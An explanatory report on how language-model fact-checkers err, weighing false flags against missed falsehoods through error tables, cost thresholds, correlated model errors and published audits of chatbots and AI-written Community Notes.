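# False flags and missed falsehoods when language models check facts

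## What an automated fact-checker does and how it can err

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true and to report that judgement to readers. Early systems were classifiers trained on claims that people had already labelled. Large language models, which generate text after training on very large collections of it, can do more of the work. One model can now read a claim, search the web, compare what it finds and write up the result, in many languages and often within seconds. On social media, such systems answer users' questions and draft corrections to posts, while simpler matching software applies fact-checkers' labels to copies of a debunked claim.

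The model gives each claim a verdict of true, false, mixed or unsure. Readers see this verdict as a label, which can be a tag, a note or a chatbot's reply. The system can err by marking a true claim as false or misleading (a false flag), or by marking a false claim as true or leaving it unmarked (a missed falsehood).

### From a post to a label

Suppose someone posts that the fictional Tannery Bridge has closed. A fact-checking system has to choose a claim to check, search for evidence, reach a verdict, write an explanation and show a label. Researchers divide this work differently. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) lists four stages, while *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) lists three, combining the verdict and explanation. The CheckThat! lab, which sets shared tasks for researchers in this field, adds a search for existing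 fact-checks of the same claim, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). None of these schemes includes showing the label, the only step most readers see.

No system checks every post, so the Tannery Bridge post must first be selected. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how posts are selected for the Community Writer, a program that drafts notes for posts on X (formerly Twitter). X sorts candidate posts into feeds by how strongly users have signalled doubt, for instance by requesting a note or asking a chatbot whether the post is true. A separate model then uses the post's text, views, reposts and author history to predict whether any note on it would win approval. In the largest feed, that model let through about 17 percent of posts. If only forty people have seen the bridge post, it probably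 won't be checked, whether or not it is true.

A post may also contain several claims. "Tannery Bridge closed on Monday after inspectors found cracks" contains at least three, and each could be wrong while the others are right. The stage-wise benchmark therefore has the model split a complex claim into parts before it searches.

An automated fact-checker may be unable to reach the obvious source for a claim, such as the local roads department for a claim about a bridge. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes building a program that drafts notes on US election rumours and finding that state and local government sites frequently block automated retrieval. Officials may answer a rumour on Facebook or X, where a person can read the answer but the bot may not be able to fetch it. The bot then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat the information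 elsewhere. New events are even harder to check, because someone who knows the circumstances has to find out what happened before there is anything to retrieve.

The search on Tannery Bridge might return a two-year-old article about a closure for repairs and an undated tourist guide that lists the bridge among the town's crossings. Neither page shows whether the bridge is closed now, so the model can err either way. If the bridge closed this morning and the model relies on the guide, it will call the claim false, which is a false flag. If the bridge is open and the model takes the old article for current news, it will call the claim true, which is a missed falsehood. The model could also answer "unsure", or "mixed" if it learned that the bridge was shut to lorries but open to cars.

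The next step is to write the explanation. Some systems write it to fit a verdict already reached, though readers may take it as the reasoning that led to the verdict. The DS@GT system, for example, gives a language model a professional fact-checker's verdict and has it write an article towards that conclusion. This helps the article reach the right conclusion when the verdict is right. It presumably produces an equally fluent article when the verdict is wrong, which is a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as further evidence. The SourceMinds system audits the citations after writing, testing whether the cited evidence entails the sentence it is meant to support. That should catch an invented or irrelevant source. It would not catch the old article about Tannery Bridge, which is out of date but does support the sentence "the bridge closed for repairs".

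Many posts that an automated fact-checker judges false never get a label. Miller and colleagues give counts for the Community Writer over four weeks in June 2026. The largest feed contained 682,889 posts, of which 116,649 passed the first filter. The writing models drafted notes for 76,787 of these, the program submitted notes on 8,981 after further filtering, and 946 posts ended up publicly displaying one of its notes. These counts show how many posts dropped out at each stage, but they don't measure error, because nobody established how many of the discarded posts were false. Readers also can't tell why a post has no note. The system may never have examined the claim about Tannery Bridge, or it may have judged it true, given up for lack of sources, or drafted a correction that a filter or the human raters then stopped.

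### The error table and its measures

The table below compares the model's answers with the truth. The counts are invented and assume 200 posts about roads and bridges, 40 of them false.

| | Verdict "false" | Verdict "true" | Verdict "unsure" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 30 correct flags | 6 missed falsehoods | 4 abstentions | 40 |
| Claim is true | 8 false flags | 140 correct passes | 12 abstentions | 160 |
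| All | 38 | 146 | 16 | 200 |

In this report, "positive" means "flagged as false", just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Some papers instead count "true" or "supported" as the positive answer, so their "false positives" are missed falsehoods. A reader who takes a false positive rate from one of these papers without checking the definition will mistake one kind of error for the other.

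Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of false claims that the system flags, here 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of true claims that it does not flag, 152 of 160, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, 30 of 38, or about 79 percent. The base rate is the share of checked claims that are false, 40 of 200, or 20 percent. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table, so adding more true claims of the same kind would not change either. Precision is calculated from both rows, and it would fall because the system would wrongly flag some of the added claims.

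An abstention is a refusal to give a verdict or an answer of "unsure". The figures above count abstentions as "not flagged". Excluding the 16 unsure answers would raise the sensitivity to 30 in 36, about 83 percent, even though the verdicts are the same. Any comparison between systems therefore needs to include the abstention rate, which is 8 percent here.

Accuracy, the share of all claims on which the verdict is right, is the least informative of the common measures. The invented system scores 85 percent, but a program that called every claim true would score 80 percent without catching any false ones. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, warn that standard classification scores can mislead when a dataset's labels are unbalanced, as they are in this example. They add that such scores often reduce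 a complex answer to "correct" or "incorrect" and overlook the quality of the reasoning.

The table counts verdicts, but the number of missed falsehoods can change when we count the labels readers see. A chatbot that replies "I could not confirm this" shows the user that it has abstained. If a note-writing program abstains, the post simply appears without a note, so a false claim counts as a missed falsehood. Counted this way, the invented system missed ten false posts instead of six.

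Community Notes also leave almost no record of posts that a fact-checker judges true. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote on X between September 2025 and March 2026. All of them classed the post as misleading, compared with 82.4 percent of notes by people. R Street attributed this to X's interface for automated writers, which it said had no way to mark a post as not misleading. X's developer documentation, however, lists that option. Either X added it later or, perhaps more likely, the people who built the AI writers did not use it. The Community Writer's instructions allow the model to decline to write a note when a post is not misleading, so a verdict of "true" produces no note.

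### Where the verdicts appear

Three deployments matter most in 2026, and they differ in where a person stands between the verdict and the reader.

Nobody does this with a chatbot's reply. A user of X who doubts the post about Tannery Bridge can tag @grok beneath it and ask whether it is true, and Grok typically answers in the thread within seconds. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXAI. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account, @AskPerplexity, as The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* explains. Users choose which claims to check. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests to the two bots in eight months of 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the bots' public replies usually reach only small audiences, so a wrong verdict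 mostly misleads the person who asked and others reading the thread.

An AI-written note reaches readers more slowly because people must rate it first. In Community Notes, X users write short notes on posts and rate each other's notes, and X displays a note only when enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. X admitted the first AI note writer, a program that submits notes for people to rate, in September 2025. Outsiders can run AI note writers, as DiResta does, but X supplies most of the AI notes itself. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes, and it believed their operators were hobbyists and researchers. Indicator later corrected this, reporting that six accounts operated by X wrote over 90 percent of the AI notes in September and 55 percent of all the notes that readers saw,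 according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*.

Human approval tests whether a note is helpful rather than whether it is accurate. The Community Writer's models train on past ratings, and most of its filters predict whether raters will like a note. An accurate note fails by that standard if raters find it unnecessary. One filter checks sourcing. It compares a screenshot of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites, and rejects a note about a recycled photograph unless the original photograph appears in the source.

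When a platform labels posts automatically, human review comes first. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, runs the main example outside the United States. A professional fact-checker rates one post, and automated systems then find duplicates and attach the same label without further review. According to Meta's own reports, cited by Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union received a fact-checking label in 2025. The software mainly checks whether two posts make the same claim. A bad match could put a "false" label on a post that quotes the Tannery Bridge rumour only to deny it, and a mistaken initial rating would spread to every copy.

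### Why platforms turned to automation

Professional fact-checking is generally accurate, but there are never enough reporters to check more than a small part of what circulates. According to PolitiFact, one of the US partners in Meta's programme, fact-checkers picked claims from material that the company surfaced, then did original reporting with interviews, primary sources and public data. When they found a post false or misleading, Meta reduced its distribution and notified people who had shared it. Matching software made it possible to apply each verdict to many posts.

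On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and introducing Community Notes, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The change gave the job to volunteers, not a language model. It also meant that one fact-check no longer covered other copies of the same claim. Mündges points out that a note belongs to a single post, so every copy of a false claim needs its own note and its own round of ratings. A note also doesn't reduce a post's reach. In a year and a half, Community Notes in the US produced a little over 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors.

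A Meta spokesperson nonetheless told Mantzarlis (2026), for *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, that the new system labels twice as many posts on a given day as the old US programme did. It is unclear to outsiders whether that comparison includes the duplicates that matching software used to label. The European figure suggests that duplicates made up most of the volume. Mantzarlis also found that very few of the Instagram posts debunked by the news agency AFP carried a note, so the volunteers seem to be correcting different claims from the ones professionals would pick.

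Volunteers are also in short supply, and the effort of writing notes limits how many they produce and delays them. X's AI writers address this shortage. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed daily has risen by 86 percent since X began allowing AI writers. In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries, where it kept professional fact-checking during the test. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board considers notes an insufficient replacement and thinks Meta should keep both.

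## How to weigh a false flag against a missed falsehood

Suppose a model estimates a 70 percent chance that the post about Tannery Bridge is false. To decide whether to label the post, the platform also has to judge how bad it would be to label it if it is true, and how bad it would be to leave it unlabeled if it is false. Platforms make this judgment even if they never write it down, because any system that flags some posts and passes others has a threshold.

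### From two costs to a threshold

Let F be the cost of a false flag, M the cost of a missed falsehood, and p the probability that the post is false. Flagging is a mistake only if the post is true, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the post alone is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

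p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false flag is four times as bad as a missed falsehood, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the system should leave the bridge post alone. If a missed falsehood is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the system should flag some posts that are probably true. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole sum, while refusing an honest customer mainly causes annoyance.

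The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. Doubling both doesn't change it, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a misled reader. It is enough to say how many missed falsehoods one would accept to avoid one false flag. The ratio can still change from post to post, just as the bank's loss grows with the size of the payment. A larger audience makes both errors worse, so reach alone may not move the threshold much. The subject of the claim probably matters more.

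Both costs should be measured against what would have happened if the system had judged the post correctly. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in a published dataset on German loan applicants. Its cost table included a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. A fact-checking operator would make a similar mistake by counting the harm that a label prevents twice, once as a benefit of flagging and once as a cost of missing. A correct label also doesn't usually prevent all the harm of a false post. If it prevents only half, flagging saves M/2 rather than M, and when the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises from one half to two thirds.

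### Scanning every post and answering a question

The table below shows results for a checker that catches 90 percent of false posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. It compares a million posts from a general feed, where 2 percent are false, with a million posts of which half are false. The figures are invented.

| | General feed, 2% false | Half the posts false |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 20,000 | 500,000 |
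| Correct flags | 18,000 | 450,000 |
| Missed falsehoods | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| False flags | 49,000 | 25,000 |
| All flags | 67,000 | 475,000 |
| Precision | 27% | 95% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. Most of its flags in the general feed are wrong because true posts outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so the 5 percent of true posts it wrongly flags outnumber all the false posts.

Whether the checker is worth running depends on how bad a missed falsehood is compared with a false flag. In the general feed, it catches 18,000 falsehoods but raises 49,000 false flags, so it does more good than harm only if a missed falsehood is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false flag. If the two are equally bad, the platform would do better to switch it off. Where half the posts are false, it catches 450,000 falsehoods and raises 25,000 false flags, so it is worth running even if a false flag is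 17 times as bad as a missed falsehood.

If the operator wants four in five flags to be right in the general feed while still catching 90 percent of the false posts, the checker must wrongly flag fewer than 0.5 percent of true posts, a tenth of the present rate. Raising the threshold won't achieve this by itself, because it also lets more falsehoods through. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek quotes a study for the European Parliament to make the point that, at a given level of technical performance, a system can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. She treats this trade-off as the central problem of content moderation.

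A checker with 27 percent precision cannot be applying a threshold of 0.8 to correct probabilities, because every flagged post would then have at least an 80 percent chance of being false, and precision would be at least 80 percent. One likely cause is that developers trained or tuned the model on examples half of which were false. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the model's estimates, which is easiest to follow in odds. An estimate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. In a feed where only 2 percent of posts are false, the starting odds of falsehood are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 49, or about 7.5 percent. The model's estimate would have to be 99.5 percent for the corrected figure to reach 80 percent. The correction assumes that false posts in the feed are rarer than those in the training data but otherwise similar, which is doubtful when rumours change from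 week to week.

A chatbot that answers questions gets a very different mix of posts, because people ask about what they already doubt. In *Fact-check?*, Grok judged about half of such posts to be true. That is much closer to the right-hand column, although doubted posts are probably harder to judge than average, so the checker's error rates would not be the same. A "true" verdict also has a different value, because it answers the person who asked, whereas a system that scans a feed normally shows nothing when it judges a post true. A threshold that suits scanning a feed can therefore be badly wrong for answering questions. AI note writers fall somewhere between the two, since X offers them posts that users have already questioned.

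### Who pays for each error

A false flag harms the person who posted, who loses credibility and may lose reach or income if the platform also demotes the post. It also harms readers who needed the information and now distrust it. Some groups bear more of these losses than others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, pointed to reports that automated moderation mistakes at Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). An average false-flag rate can hide a much higher rate for one group.

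The harm from a missed falsehood falls on readers who act on the claim and on people who may never have seen it, such as a patient who catches an infection from one of those readers. The person who posted it usually loses nothing. A wrongly flagged speaker knows about the label and has a reason to object, but someone harmed by a missed falsehood often can't trace the harm to a post. A platform that counts complaints will therefore probably underestimate its misses.

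Both errors occurred in a health case at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 6, 2020, Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop people profiteering from the emergency. Within a month its automated filters were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while scammers' adverts still got through, as Douek recounts. Facebook relaxed the ban for non-medical masks in June. The filters enforced an advertising rule and did not judge whether claims were true, but the example shows that a correction can come too late, since restoring an advert in June does not help someone who needed a mask in April. False health claims can also do lasting damage, because people may fall ill before they change their minds. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence from the United Kingdom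 and the United States that exposure to misinformation lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by more than 6 percentage points.

Elections have a deadline, which makes either error hard to reverse. After the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump and political allies spread false claims that attacked its legitimacy, and a violent attack on the Capitol followed. Most major platforms suspended Trump's accounts only after the attack, which, unlike a suspension, could not be reversed. It is hard to say how much any one post contributed. A model might also put a false flag on a true election-morning post warning that a polling station has moved. If a person removes the flag the next day, the correction comes too late for anyone who went to the old address.

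In emergencies, people often have little time and few other sources. Cory Doctorow's blog Pluralistic (2022), summarising work by Douek, mentions platforms that censored posts by Palestinians during violence in Gaza and posts by Syrians that contained evidence of war crimes. If a platform deletes the only copy of a video, no appeal can restore what it recorded. Facebook made the opposite error in 2020, when it left up a militia's event page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Users had reported the event 455 times, or 66 percent of all event reports that day. The page broke a rule against organising that resembles incitement rather than making a false claim, but it shows how little time a platform may have to correct a miss.

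Several of these cases involve removal, which is harsher than a label. Douek argues that stronger intrusions on speech need stronger justification, and that attaching a link to every post about 5G calls for fewer safeguards than deleting an account. F is smaller for a label, but a label also prevents less of M because people can still read the post. A platform that can label, demote or remove a post therefore needs a threshold for each action, and the one for removal should normally be the highest.

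### One mistake in a thousand places

Suppose 1,000 posts repeat the rumour about Tannery Bridge, and each checker has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it. If 1,000 people each check one post independently, the number of wrong verdicts will usually be close to 100. If a single model checks every post against the same evidence, it will probably get all of them right, but there is a 10 percent chance that it gets all 1,000 wrong. The expected number of errors is 100 in both cases. However, a reader who sees two people's verdicts conflict has a reason to look again, while the model's verdicts all agree even when they are wrong.

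Pooling people's judgements also makes errors less frequent when their mistakes are independent. If three checkers each err 10 percent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Asking one model three times helps little if it makes the same mistake each time.

*Fact-check?* reports an earlier experiment in which professional fact-checkers, rating the same 188 posts, agreed only 59.3 percent of the time. With that much disagreement, pooling ratings can cancel some errors, though it also suggests that many of the posts had no obvious verdict. People can also share a bias, which pooling doesn't remove. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that Community Notes raters tend to avoid claims that take effort to check, and tests the idea on about 2,250 vaccine-related posts. If that is right, adding more raters won't help much with a false claim that takes an hour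 to disprove.

A second model's approval of a fact-check is weaker evidence than a second opinion normally would be, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

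*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions with known outcomes, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Some of the agreement may simply reflect how hard each question was. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without depending on each other, so whether they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. Neither set of questions consisted of fact-checks, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. Those models presumably make fewer mistakes, but the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors suggests that the remaining mistakes could be more alike.

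The same concern applies to platforms that buy the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because everyone fails on the same cases. However, an operator who discovers a repeated error and has kept a record of the posts can correct all 1,000 at once, whereas 100 scattered human errors must each be discovered separately.

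Repetition matters for the threshold only when errors do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. One false flag on a flood warning may do little harm if ten other copies carry no label, but a false flag on every copy could persuade a whole town to ignore the warning. The harm from each flag then depends on how many others the model is about to issue. The harm from missed falsehoods can grow in the same way, so repetition is a reason to take more care before applying one verdict to many posts, but not always a reason to raise the threshold.

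### The case that false flags are worse

People who worry most about false flags usually argue from the speaker's interests. In US free-speech law, courts can strike down a rule that catches too much protected speech, even if much of what it forbids could lawfully be banned. Douek quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's summary of the whole tradition, "that false-positives are not to be tolerated". There are good reasons for this lopsided preference. Whoever has the power to decide what is false can use it against opponents, and people who are unsure where the line is may stay silent. Kozyreva and colleagues mention the Russian law of March 2022 that set jail terms of up to 15 years for "fake" information about the war against Ukraine. A company that labels posts can't jail people as a state can, but using a model to judge millions of posts still gives a few people a great deal of influence.

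This argument is much stronger against removal than against labels. A label leaves the speaker's words in place and adds to them, which fits the older idea that the best answer to a falsehood is more speech. The better argument against labels is that they may lead readers to distrust accurate news.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news items. Participants told the two apart well, rating true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. They were somewhat worse at recognising true news as true than false news as false. Their ratings of true news fell short of "accurate" by more than their ratings of false news rose above "inaccurate". The difference was 0.32 standard deviations, which Pfänder and Altay call a small effect.

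Pfänder and Altay argue that this doubt may do more damage than gullibility, because people see far more true news than false. In an invented example, a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, rejects a fifth of the true ones and believes two fifths of the false ones. That reader wrongly rejects 19 stories and wrongly believes 2. A false flag would push them further toward rejecting true stories, the error they already make more often.

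That is a reason to worry about false flags, but the meta-analysis measures how people rate news, not how much harm follows when they are wrong, so it doesn't give a ratio for weighing the two errors. One of the two mistaken beliefs could matter more than all 19 doubts. Whether people lean towards doubt or belief also depends on how researchers choose the news. Most of the studies took their falsehoods from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as US outlets published them, and found that people leaned towards believing false news. Those headlines are closer to what a system scanning the news would process, so an operator should be wary of applying the main result to a live feed.

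Meta has acted on the speaker's side of the argument. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", which means a higher threshold. He called this a trade-off that would catch "less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer posts, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. A few months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by about half, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas. If so, the old threshold was too low under almost any weighting of the two kinds of error, because raising it prevented many wrongful removals and let through very little extra violating content. However, these are Meta's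 own measurements, and they concern posts that break its rules, most of which have nothing to do with truth.

### The case that missed falsehoods are worse

The opposing argument is that missed falsehoods can harm people who had no part in the exchange. A speaker chooses to post and can contest a label or post again, but someone who catches measles from an unvaccinated neighbour made no such choice. Kozyreva and colleagues connect this to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may limit a freedom to prevent harm to others. They also distinguish telling a friend something unfounded from broadcasting it to a virtually unlimited audience. On this view, a right to speak does not include a right to amplification, and a wrongly flagged speaker loses less than the free-speech tradition assumes.

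Physical harm is also harder to repair than a damaged reputation, and a false claim can keep spreading while a checker waits for certainty. Concern for free speech can be another reason to avoid missing falsehoods. Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, responded to Meta's change by warning that harassment can drive people to silence themselves or leave online spaces. A platform that relaxes its filters may lose some speech as well as gain some. This argument concerns abuse, so it applies to false claims only when people use them to attack someone.

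Much of the US public accepts strong action against harmful falsehoods. Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed 2,564 Americans in late 2021 and showed each 16 invented cases of an account posting misinformation. The cases varied in topic, who held the account, how many followers it had, whether it had posted misinformation before and how severe the consequences were. Respondents chose to remove the posts in 58 percent of cases about climate change denial, 66 percent about vaccines, 69 percent about election denial and 71 percent about Holocaust denial. Severe consequences, compared with none, raised the chance of removing the post by 9 percentage points and of suspending the account by 19. A repeated offence raised the chance of removal by 4 points and of suspension by 17.

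These results suggest that M should vary with the topic and the likely harm, which counts against using one ratio for every claim. They don't show how bad the public would consider a false flag, because the researchers told respondents that the posts were false or misleading and what harm had resulted. That puts p close to 1, where the threshold rule favors flagging at almost any ratio. Respondents who left a post up were mostly objecting to the removal of speech even when it is false, which is a separate concern from wrongly removing something true. A survey about automated labels would have to give respondents the model's confidence, such as 80 percent, and have them decide knowing they could be wrong.

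Respondents also disagreed with one another. When asked to choose, 47 percent put protecting free expression ahead of preventing disinformation. Republicans were almost evenly split on removal in three of the four topics and mostly left climate change denial up, while only a small minority of Democrats left any of the content up. The parties differed partly because they disagreed about the facts, and people who believed the claims were less willing to remove them. But Republicans and Democrats who rejected the claims still differed, so better information would probably not lead people to agree on a ratio.

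### Choosing a ratio without agreement

Douek argues that moderation at this scale will always produce errors, so platforms should decide openly which errors they prefer. The pandemic forced such a choice in 2020, when platforms sent their human moderators home. They relied more on automated tools and warned users to expect more mistaken removals. They could instead have moderated less and let more harmful content through. Lawmakers also make this kind of choice, often without admitting it. When they set removal deadlines so short that only software can meet them, such as an hour, platforms will tend to remove too much.

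Douek finds no single correct threshold even for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which almost everyone condemns. The internet company Cloudflare offers its customers a tool that compares uploads with known abuse images. A strict matching threshold misses some of them, and a loose one sends investigators too many innocent pictures. Cloudflare let each customer choose, because sites differ in their risks and in how much they can review. Factual claims vary far more than these images, and platforms have less agreement to draw on. Critics of this sort of balancing object that the interests have no common unit. Douek quotes Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who compared it to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. She thinks the objection is overstated but accepts that platforms have no special competence or mandate to set the weights. She also warns that "errors are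 inevitable" can become an excuse for negligence, so she wants platforms to disclose their error rates and defend them.

Her argument supports choosing a ratio explicitly but doesn't support any particular number, and it gives good reason to expect different numbers for different actions and topics. Douek (2022) adds in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual mistakes afterwards is not enough, because they result from earlier decisions about the system's design.

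Disagreement about the ratio F/M matters less when a post is very likely to be true or very likely to be false. A post is worth flagging whenever F/M is smaller than p/(1 − p). At a 97 percent chance of falsehood, that limit is about 32, so even someone who considers a false flag 30 times as bad as a miss would flag the post. At 60 percent the limit is 1.5, so modest differences in values can change the answer. Someone who considers false flags four times as bad as misses and someone who considers misses four times as bad as false flags would disagree only about posts between 20 and 80 percent, such as the bridge post at 70 percent. An operator who can't settle the ratio could label posts above that band, leave alone those below it, and either abstain on the rest or send them to a person. This works only if the model's probabilities are right for the posts it is checking and its errors aren't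 heavily concentrated in one kind of claim.

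## Which way language models err on true and false claims

Some language models err mostly by accepting false claims, others by flagging true ones as false, and the same model can shift from one error to the other when it is given a search engine. An operator who picks a model by its published accuracy therefore doesn't know which error it will make more often.

To learn which way a model errs, a tester has to give it both true and false claims and count the mistakes on each separately. The 2026 chatbot audits by NPR and NewsGuard used only false claims. Four studies from 2025 used both, but they tested models that companies have since replaced, so their error rates apply only to those older models. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but several of the causes lie in the claims, the search results and the scoring, and a better model doesn't remove those.

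### Audits that use only false claims

In July 2026 NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks online falsehoods, tested six chatbots that could search the web. They asked each chatbot two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

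The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as plain repetitions of false claims. When the testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never ran it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunks.

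NewsGuard also runs its own recurring test. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The May 2026 edition used the same design. NewsGuard words each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards, according to a Euronews (2025) report on an earlier round. NPR's test had no malicious prompts, so its failure rate isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's.

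NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts every answer into "debunk", "non-response" or "misinformation". The test contains no true claims, so it has no category for a true claim that the chatbot wrongly rejects. A program that answered "that is false" to every question would get a perfect score. A chatbot that began rejecting more claims of every kind would therefore appear to improve, even if it had started telling users that real events never happened. NewsGuard fills in only the row for false claims in the first section's error table, which gives sensitivity but neither specificity nor precision.

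This is a reasonable design for NewsGuard's purpose, which is to track how readily chatbots spread known falsehoods. It would also be easy to extend. The testers could have also asked whether Russia shelled the monastery, and a chatbot that denied this too would have shown it was rejecting the whole subject rather than just the false version.

### How search changed the errors on true and false claims

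Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, used both true and false claims. They asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4, to write news stories from prompts that contained an error. Some errors were glaring, such as the late basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Others were small, such as a tennis final on the right court but the wrong day. The researchers split the stories into single claims, checked each by hand and asked the models to judge them.

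GPT-4o judged 697 of these claims twice, first from memory and then with up to five Google results pasted into its instructions. The table gives its verdicts. Those counted as right include the rare ones reached through wrong reasoning.

| GPT-4o's verdict | 165 true claims, from memory | 165 true claims, with search | 532 false claims, from memory | 532 false claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
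| Right | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) | 206 (39%) | 381 (72%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2%) | 24 (15%) | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |
| None | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the models were better at confirming true claims than at refuting false ones. Answering from memory, GPT-4o correctly judged 87 percent of the true claims but only 39 percent of the false ones. Wrong verdicts explain little of that gap, because GPT-4o declined to judge more than half of the false claims. GLM-4 declined to judge 70 percent of them. Users would often have been left without an answer, but they would rarely have been misled.

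Search cut GPT-4o's abstentions from 45 to 16 percent of all claims, but its wrong verdicts rose from 5 to 13 percent. Search helped only on the false claims. On the true ones, GPT-4o gave fewer right verdicts, abstained more often and produced six times as many false flags. The overall share of right verdicts still rose from 50 to 71 percent, but only because three-quarters of the claims were false. At these rates, search gives more right verdicts only if at least 36 percent of the claims are false. In a general feed where 2 percent are false, GPT-4o would have given fewer right verdicts with search than without it.

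The 15 percent false-flag rate is based on only 165 true claims, so the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 21 percent. Even the low end is well above GPT-4o's 2 percent from memory. The search was also crude, because the program sent each claim to Google unchanged and passed on short snippets, whereas a current chatbot can rephrase the query and open the pages. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, Yao and colleagues blamed 55 on irrelevant results, 27 on bad reasoning and 10 on searches that found nothing. Better retrieval should therefore prevent many of these errors, but the study doesn't show whether it would prevent as many false flags as missed falsehoods.

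### Models that lean in opposite directions

In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models without search on 20,435 Chinese claims, 10,497 true and 9,938 false. GPT-4o did best, with 76 percent accuracy on claims from after its training data ended and 86 percent on older ones. The paper reports that small models tend to call most claims misinformation, but its scores show the opposite for at least one of them.

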